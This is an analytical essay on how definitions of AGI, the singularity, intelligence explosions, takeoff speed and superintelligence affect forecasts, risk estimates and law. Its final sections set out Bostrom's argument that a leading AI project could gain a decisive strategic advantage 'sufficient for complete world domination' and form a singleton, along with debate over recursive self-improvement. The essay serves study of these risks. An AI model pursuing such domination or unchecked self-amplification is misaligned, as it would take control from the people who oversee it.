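# How definitions of transformative AI shape forecasts, risk estimates and policy choices

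## What a definition does, and how definitions can be judged

Researchers, companies and governments use several terms for AI systems far more capable than those of the early 2020s, and for the changes such systems might bring. The best known are artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence, transformative AI and the singularity. These terms appear in forecasts, risk estimates, laws and contracts, but each has several definitions that describe different events.

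Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another expects it in 2055. The first means a system that can do most of what an office employee does at a computer, while the second means machines that can do every job, including plumbing and nursing, more cheaply than people can. The forecasts would both be right if software could do the desk work in 2028 and robots mastered the last manual trade in 2055. Surveys of AI researchers show the same effect, with dates for different milestones decades apart.

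AGI, in the broadest sense, is AI that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which humans, which tasks and which test. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The singularity is a period in which AI-driven change becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer help predict what comes next. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and writers describe it by how long it takes. A future is unipolar if one system or its owner dominates it, and multipolar if many comparable systems share it. Agency is the capacity to choose and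 carry out plans in pursuit of goals, and only some definitions of advanced AI require it.

These are only the most prominent of many definitions. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It groups the terms by what they describe: the form of the system (AGI, superintelligence), the technical path towards it ("seed AI"), its effects on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. Writers use several of the form-based terms, including "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI", inconsistently and interchangeably. The review does not conclude that such terms are useless. Governments have environmental and energy policies even though "environment" and "energy" are also vague. But a legal duty that depends on a vague term can easily cover too many systems or too few.

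### Reporting, stipulating, operationalizing

A lexical definition, as Philosophy Pages explains, reports how a community already uses a term, and it is correct to the extent that the report is accurate. A stipulative definition freely assigns a meaning to a new term. Nobody can refute a stipulation, though it may turn out to be useless. When an author stipulates a new meaning for an old word, readers tend to keep assuming the old meaning, which causes confusion. Most definitions of AGI mix the two kinds, in that the author chooses a meaning and then presents it as the one everyone already used.

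Operationalization replaces a vague concept with a condition that someone can check. In a 2020 book on definition, Hitchcock gives the example of a statistician drafting a labour force survey, who needs a question that determines whether a person without a job counts as "unemployed". The statistician cannot settle the hard cases with a dictionary, but cannot pick just any rule either, because the resulting figure has to be relevant to what people wanted to know when they asked about unemployment. Forecasters face the same task when they write a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether a predicted event has happened.

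Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, split measuring a concept into two steps. The first is to choose a conception, meaning a specific interpretation of the broad concept, and the second is to turn that conception into a metric. Their main example is fairness in automated lending. An auditor could compare the share of each group that receives loans, the rate at which the system wrongly approves people in each group, or the rate at which it rightly approves them. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all cases no system can do best on all such measures at once, so somebody has to choose among them. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, lenders who equalized approval rates gave many loans to poorer applicants who could not repay them, and in a substantial number of runs the defaults harmed those applicants more than the extra loans helped them.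 Equalizing the rates of wrongful approval did not produce that gap in defaults.

An operationalization of AGI can fail by starting from the wrong conception or by choosing a poor metric for it. "Does the work of an office employee" may be the wrong conception for a government that worries about biological weapons, and a score on a set of written tests may be a poor metric for office work.

A good metric can later stop tracking the thing lawmakers chose it to represent, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification". This has happened even with conditions that could be checked precisely. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", but Soviet engineers then developed a system that could place warheads in space without, strictly, putting them into orbit. In the 1990s American export rules defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of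 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the rules still became steadily worse at keeping computing power from adversaries.

### What a word entails, presupposes and suggests

Critics of AI vocabulary often complain that a term contains a hidden assumption, such as that change will be sudden, that one system will dominate, or that machines will want things. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how the assumption is attached to the term. There are three ways this can happen, all of which can be illustrated with the word "retired".

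"Maria has retired" *entails* that Maria no longer does her old job, so adding "and she still does it full time" creates a contradiction.

The sentence also *presupposes* that Maria had a job to leave. A presupposition remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "Maria has not retired" and "Has Maria retired?" both presuppose that she had a job. If she never had one, the right response is to reject the question rather than answer no.

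Most listeners will also picture a woman in her sixties. The customary use of "retired" only *suggests* this, so a speaker can say otherwise without contradiction: "Maria retired at 34, after selling her company."

Two people can seriously disagree over what a statement suggests, even when what each of them literally says is true. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine one person saying that a helium nucleus contains one proton and another objecting that it contains two. On a common analysis of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker has also implied that there is exactly one proton, which is false, so the second is right to object.

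The same tests can be applied to a criticism of the term "AGI". The Institute for Law & AI warns that future-oriented terms of this kind may import technological determinism, the idea that a certain sort of machine is bound to come, and so draw attention away from whether anyone should build it. The word "AGI" does not entail that such a machine is coming, because "AGI is impossible" is a coherent sentence. Nor does the word presuppose it. The question "When will AGI arrive?" does, but only because of the word "when". The term does suggest that AGI is coming, because people have spent years hearing it in sentences about arrival dates and races, so the warning is right about how people talk but wrong about what "AGI" means.

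How someone can reject an assumption attached to a term depends on how it is attached. If the term entails the assumption, they have to stop applying the term or redefine it. If a question presupposes the assumption, they can refuse the question. If the term only suggests it, a disclaimer should be enough, but in practice it often is not. Courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, and a judge may not understand "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" as specialists do. The kind of attachment can also vary with the definition. One author may include great speed in the definition of "singularity", so that the word entails it, while another leaves speed out and only the word's history suggests it. Anyone who objects that a term carries a hidden assumption therefore needs to say which definition they mean.

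### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Once someone identifies an assumption in a concept, they have to decide whether the concept is better with or without it. Philosophers call the study of such decisions conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) gives Cappelen's account, in which conceptual engineering involves assessing representational devices (chiefly words and concepts), proposing improvements to them, and trying to get people to adopt the improvements. A device can be defective because it hinders reasoning, causes moral or political harm, holds back a theory, or has an incoherent or incomplete meaning. A person who finds a defect in a concept can accept the defect, improve the concept, abandon it, or replace it only for certain purposes.

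The oldest worked-out method is Rudolf Carnap's *explication*, which he described most fully in 1950. An explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one. It begins with informal clarification, in which examples single out the use that matters, and then the new concept has to do well on four criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out as matters of degree:

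- *Similarity*: the new concept preserves the intended uses of the old one, though not necessarily every application of it.
- *Exactness*: its rules of use are clear, where possible because it belongs to a precise system of other concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state general laws or to connect with established theories.
- *Simplicity*: it is no more complicated than the other three criteria require.

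Carnap accepted less similarity to the old concept when the gain was large enough. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept supported better generalizations. Moving from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to a temperature in degrees also made the concept more exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the definition of a planet as a recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. The term became much more exact with only a modest loss of similarity, since Pluto was the only one of the nine familiar planets to lose its status.

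Carnap's own work on "confirmation" bears more directly on words like AGI, because he found that the word covered two concepts. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* in the absolute sense if the probability of *H* given *E*, written *P*(*H* | *E*), exceeds some threshold. It confirms *H* in the incremental sense if it raises the probability, so that *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than *P*(*H*). Suppose a medical test raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The result confirms the disease incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 50 per cent. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible-looking principles about confirmation together imply, absurdly, that every statement confirms every other. Carnap attributed this to mixing the two concepts, since some of the principles hold for one and some for the other. An argument makes the same mistake if it takes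 one premise from a weak definition of AGI ("it is nearly here") and the next from a strong one ("it will do all human work").

Carnap held that an explication can be better or worse for a purpose, but not correct. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who works on gender and race, uses a method called ameliorative analysis, in which she first asks what purpose we want a concept to serve and then which concept would serve it best. In her best-known application the purpose is to understand and fight injustice, so she defines "woman" in terms of a subordinate social position, knowing that this departs from ordinary usage. People who reject her definition often do so because they want to use the word for a different purpose, and her method at least makes that difference explicit.

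If a definition is judged by its purpose, the standard of success varies with that purpose. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, lists four situations that call for revising or introducing a concept. A concept that generates paradoxes needs a revision that removes them. A concept that serves a harmful function, as slurs do, needs a change that interrupts the harmful inferences. Sometimes a new technology or social aim requires a new term, which succeeds if it does the new job. And sometimes an old concept can no longer do its old job. Her example is death. People use the concept to determine when doctors may stop treatment and when heirs may inherit, but artificial respiration and organ transplants have made the everyday version too imprecise for that.

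For AI the Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three purposes: to build the technology, to study its effects and to regulate it. A laboratory can work towards a loosely defined goal for years. A regulator cannot, and the review takes over a stricter list from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, on which a legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the definition will cover it. These demands pull against one another. A numerical threshold is precise and easy to check beforehand, but the export rules of the 1990s show what it lacks in flexibility. (Critics of the whole enterprise ask whether redefinition merely changes the subject, as Peter Strawson objected to Carnap, and, with Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling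 Concepts*, who has the authority to prescribe new concepts.)

### Disputes about words

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a term means. His opening example, taken from William James, is a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes from north of it to east, south and west, but he never passes from its front to its side to its back. Everyone agrees on who moved where, and the dispute ends once someone separates these two senses of "go round".

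His test is to ban the term and have the parties look for a sentence, worded without it, that they still disagree about and whose settlement would help settle the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had substance and they can argue about that sentence instead; otherwise, it was probably verbal. The test doesn't work for terms so basic that no other words can replace them. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement, but they would still disagree.

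Chalmers suggests numbering the meanings of X in questions of the form "What is X?" For the two forecasters, AGI₁ is the system that does office work and AGI₂ is the set of machines that do every job. We can then ask both forecasters for both dates. If each answers 2028 for AGI₁ and 2055 for AGI₂, they never disagreed. If the first instead expects AGI₂ by 2032, because automated engineers will solve robotics quickly, they disagree by 23 years about how fast progress in software turns into progress in machines. The test can also reveal false agreement, since two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may expect very different futures.

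Some verbal disputes are worth having. Chalmers himself makes an exception for law, contracts and words with strong moral connotations, where what a term covers can have serious consequences. Plunkett and Sundell go further and argue that people constantly use a word to advocate a way of using it, which they call *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, two cooks agree on how a chili tastes but disagree over whether it is "spicy". They are settling whether to add more spice, since cooks stop seasoning once a dish counts as spicy. In another, callers to a sports programme agree on the racehorse Secretariat's victories but argue over whether he was an athlete, because the title brings honour. In a 2002 document, the US Department of Justice confined "torture" to pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. A critic who replies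 that waterboarding *is* torture may mean something different by the word, but still disagrees with the department about how to treat prisoners. Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Her objection limits how much the idea can explain, but it doesn't rule out cases like the chili.

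The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet shows how the two approaches fit together. Chalmers uses it as an example of a dispute that may well disappear once people stop using the word "planet", while Plunkett and Sundell list it among disputes that can be genuine. Both can be right, because astronomers who agree on Pluto's size and orbit may still disagree about which classification serves astronomy better. Arguments about whether a given model "is AGI" often have this structure. Two people who agree on which tests the model passed and which tasks it failed will still have a reason to argue if a contract lapses or a legal duty begins once the label applies.

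## Singularity and intelligence explosion: the assumption of speed

Writers have used "singularity" for at least three ideas: a limit on what people can predict, a long trend of accelerating technology, and a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Most people associate the word with sudden change, but whether it entails sudden change depends on which idea the writer means. The argument for the feedback loop dates from 1965, eighteen years before the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity".

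### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in the steps that Good left unstated. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
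3. People designed the machine, so a better designer than people can design something better than it.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the same step repeats.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. (That line had a proviso, which Gizmodo includes and many quotations omit: the machine has to be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.)

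Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition, but step 4 needs a further premise, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Suppose instead that a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

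The argument also contains no dates. Chalmers adds rough time frames in a reconstruction with three premises. The *equivalence* premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long" (within centuries). The *extension* premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will come "soon after" (within decades). The *amplification* premise is that superintelligence will come soon after that. All three hold only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. For the extension premise, he assumes that people will build AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning. Human reproduction also creates intelligence, but simply getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

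Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise only if the words "soon after" are removed. To justify those words, Chalmers's 2010 article adds the premise that the new machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The article therefore treats speed as an addition to the feedback loop, whereas his *The Singularity: A Reply* defines a singularity as a "rapid increase" in intelligence to superintelligence. An increase that took two hundred years could be a singularity in the central sense of the 2010 article, but not under the later definition.

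Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Neither explosion requires the other. Machines could think ever faster without becoming more intelligent, or each generation could be more intelligent than the last and still need twenty years to build its successor.

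### Three schools

In 1983, Vinge described the singularity as a limit on understanding. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole (quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, extrapolated historical trends to predict dates for it.

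In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- *Accelerating change* (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past underestimates future change. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, and forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely.
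- *Event horizon* (Vinge). The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, since predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart.
- *Intelligence explosion* (Good). The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

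Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other strong claims, because the trend would be unpredictable under one and much faster under the other.

Simple cases show further differences between the ideas. If engineers took three centuries to develop a superintelligence by hand, its behaviour might be as opaque as Vinge feared, even without a sudden change or a feedback loop. If human inventors kept doubling the power of their tools every few years, Kurzweil's trend would continue without any machine designing another. If a feedback loop ran for a decade and then stalled at a modest level, the future would be about as predictable as before. Only Kurzweil's version includes acceleration by definition, and he thought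 that acceleration made the future easier to forecast.

People often blend the three. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Yudkowsky's scheme an event horizon is a limit on foresight, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* interprets Altman's metaphor as a point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself. Early forecasts also gave dates for different events. Chalmers lists Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge's of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030.

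### How fast does a feedback loop run?

A simple equation shows what a feedback loop implies about speed. Let *I* be the capability of AI, and suppose

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*k*.

The left side is the rate at which capability rises. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* determines how much each gain helps to produce the next. If capability doubles, progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast when *k* = 0.5, twice as fast when *k* = 1 and four times as fast when *k* = 2. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses the same equation in other letters as the common starting point of recent models. With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.1 a year, AI begins by improving at 10 per cent a year in every case:

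| *k* | Capability after *t* years | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | e^(0.1*t*) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) | 2.00 | 10.00 | infinite |

In the mathematical sense, the curve has a singularity only when *k* is above 1, because otherwise it does not reach infinity at a finite date. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and adds that people now commonly use the word for any rapid takeoff.

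If an intelligence explosion is a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next, all three rows describe one. Even with *k* = 0.5, the yearly gain grows from 0.10 to 0.15 over the decade. But percentage growth slows from 10 per cent a year to less than 7, which few people would call an explosion.

A true singularity also doesn't have to come soon. With *k* = 1.1, the curve reaches infinity only after a hundred years, and after ten years it is at 2.87, barely above the exponential. Growth can also be fast without a singularity. With *k* = 1 and *c* = 1, capability grows about 22,000-fold in a decade. Speed depends on both *k* and *c*, and the definitions of "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" don't specify the value of either.

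*k* depends on the returns to research effort. Ord shows this with a model in which AI systems research AI efficiency on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, twice as many produce only 2^*λ* times as much, with *λ* at most 1. Each doubling also leaves ideas that are harder to find, so the percentage growth in efficiency from a given number of researchers falls by a factor of 2^*β*. Together these effects give *k* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.7, the model has a singularity when *β* is 0.5 (*k* = 1.2) but not when *β* is 0.9 (*k* = 0.8).

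The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real research goes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Solomonoff's four-year singularity requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely in real research. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while, as when monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, so rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is approaching.

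Even a constant speed-up might be alarming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* ends with the case in which AI makes research ten times faster but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, so that a decade of progress would arrive every year. Evidence of a speed-up, such as the 2026 estimate for Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, is therefore relevant to the danger even though it does not establish that *k* exceeds 1.

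### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the growth assumptions. He takes the hypothesis to be the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and control humanity's fate. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. As an example of the growth that proponents envisage, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

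Thorstad argues first that claims like this are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. One reply is that world history contains such growth. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to *k* = 2. But the same history also supports Thorstad, because a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026, and growth slowed instead.

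His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more money and labour on them. This is strong evidence that *β* is above zero, but it doesn't settle whether *β* exceeds *λ*, which is what matters when better AI also enlarges the research workforce. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders already build diminishing returns into their models.

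The next two objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chip factories take years to build, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. How much these limits matter depends on what drives the explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs new chip production as well. The software explosion has the shortest delays because it doesn't have to wait for factories. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt a singularity but a much weaker reason to expect a manageable pace, since even Thorstad's arithmetic leaves room for a tenfold speed-up, which Ord considers dangerous.

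Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

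How strong this objection is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because the same progress can look linear or explosive. Ord points out that Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's "time horizon" is now one such measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. But Ord warns that a system's time horizon could become infinite while it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn continually.

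Thorstad's critique of Chalmers is more damaging. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers noted that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small step above an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that it confuses intelligence with design skill. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

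In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to Thorstad and other critics by splitting the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. They defend both, but argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much harder to refute. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could change AI in ways that matter for safety within a short time. This conclusion seems right. Thorstad has good grounds for doubting hyperbolic growth sustained over many orders of magnitude, but most of his objections would not apply to a burst of growth that lasts a few years and stops well short of that.

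### When is a takeoff slow?

Forecasters who want to avoid the word "singularity" usually talk about the speed of takeoff, and have tried to make it measurable. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If a one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

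Suppose AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them two years later. Factories, power stations and robots take longer to build, so the world economy takes from 2032 to 2036 to double, growing by about 19 per cent a year, and does not double within a single year until 2039. Under Christiano's definition, this takeoff is slow. By Davidson's measure, it lasts two years, which most people would call fast. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence "fast" only if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years.

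Christiano's and Davidson's definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. AI could take fifteen years to go from performing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, while the tasks it can't yet do hold economic growth to 5 per cent a year. If output then doubled within twelve months of AI mastering the last tasks, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even though it took fifteen years by Davidson's.

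Neither definition requires *k* to be above 1, and each suits a different question. Christiano's would help a finance ministry that wants to know whether a few years of rapid growth will come before very rapid growth, although officials could apply it with certainty only after the event. Davidson's is useful to someone asking how long safety researchers will have to study partly capable systems, but using it means deciding what counts as a fifth of all cognitive work.

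### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and put each of three sets of questions about an intelligence explosion to roughly 300 of them. The questions were about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

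One set of questions concerned a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress. The median respondent gave this a 20 per cent chance within two years of HLMI and an 80 per cent chance within thirty, so the typical respondent expected explosive progress eventually but not at once. Another set concerned AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty (the survey's text gives the longer period as twenty years, but its table gives thirty). The answers to both sets had hardly changed since 2016.

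The remaining question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, the median respondent chose "41–60%". That is well above the 20 per cent for explosive progress within two years, but the argument allows a longer period and assumes that AI already does nearly all research and development. It also describes a tenfold speed-up, so respondents could accept it without believing in a mathematical singularity.

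Later work hasn't settled the term's definition. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers still divided over whether such an explosion is possible. Its glossary defines one as AI building better AI, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which is the case *k* = 1. It also cites a definition by Yudkowsky, in which investment in better cognition brings accelerating returns. A researcher who expects steady exponential growth could therefore expect an intelligence explosion under the glossary's definition but not under Yudkowsky's.

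## Superintelligence: the assumption of a single dominant system

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain that matters. This definition allows for any number of superintelligences and doesn't require that they control anything, though readers often picture a single machine that controls the world. The idea of a single dominant system comes from a separate argument in the same book.

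The definition also leaves open which humans the machine has to outperform. Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used the best human brains as the standard. In the 2014 definition, he wrote only "humans", which could mean an average person, the leading expert in each field or a whole research institute.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarizes:

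- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when it gains members or organizes them better.
- *Quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Someone who thinks and works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom expects that any of the forms could eventually create the others.

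The collective form has to meet a higher standard. It must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including companies and scientific fields, across many very general domains. Without that condition, a large company might already qualify. The economist Robin Hanson does call firms superintelligences, and argues in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) that they improve only slowly. But firms are an awkward example because, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, a chain store company can react to someone stealing chewing gum no faster than the employee on the spot.

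### From a lead to a singleton

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes Bostrom's case for a single dominant power. It has four steps:

1. One project is ahead of the others. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead.
2. The takeoff is fast compared with that gap, so the leader reaches superintelligence while its rivals are still far less capable.
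3. The difference gives the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".
4. The leader uses the advantage to form a *singleton*.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic as well as an AI or a dictatorship, and it could contain a vast number of people and machines pursuing their own aims. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. A singleton could end arms races, but if it turned bad, there would be no other society to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

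The definition of superintelligence entails none of the four steps. If ten rival companies each owned a machine that greatly exceeded humans in virtually every domain, there would be ten superintelligences and no singleton. A singleton could also exist without superintelligence, for example if all countries merged into a federal republic. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), doubted that superintelligence was plausible but expected that, if it came, it would arrive gradually and in many places. His view may be wrong, but it is consistent with the definition.

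The argument depends mostly on step 2, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, with the second six months behind. If capability doubles every five years, the leader is always about 7 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 64 times as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio rises over time. On the *k* = 2 curve of the previous section, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as its rival in year 5, 1.5 times in year 9 and 6 times shortly before year 10, although the rival is still six months behind.

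### How large a lead?

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary, Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better tool still does less research than the rest of the world combined, and it usually earns more by selling the tool than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

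Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" has recently grown about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to 11.25, or roughly ten. If productivity rose in proportion, which is a generous assumption, a six-month lead would give about a threefold advantage, and a 10,000-fold advantage would require a four-year lead. For a six-month lead to give a 10,000-fold advantage, growth would have to be a hundred million-fold a year.

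But AI companies are now much larger than Christiano's hypothetical team. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that Meta planned to spend up to 72 billion dollars on AI in one year. From that level, a company would need a 140-fold rise to reach the same scale, which would require a lead of a little over two years. On recent trends, then, a lead of a few months is too short, and the argument works only if takeoff is much faster. Christiano agrees that a very fast jump could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

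*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange, begun in 2008, about whether one project could make such a jump alone. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret, and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and wanted to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

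Hanson also listed conditions that make leads larger or smaller. A lead grows if early winners gain resources for the next round, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An AI that designs a better AI has improved the designer, whereas Engelbart's software helped his programmers without changing their brains.

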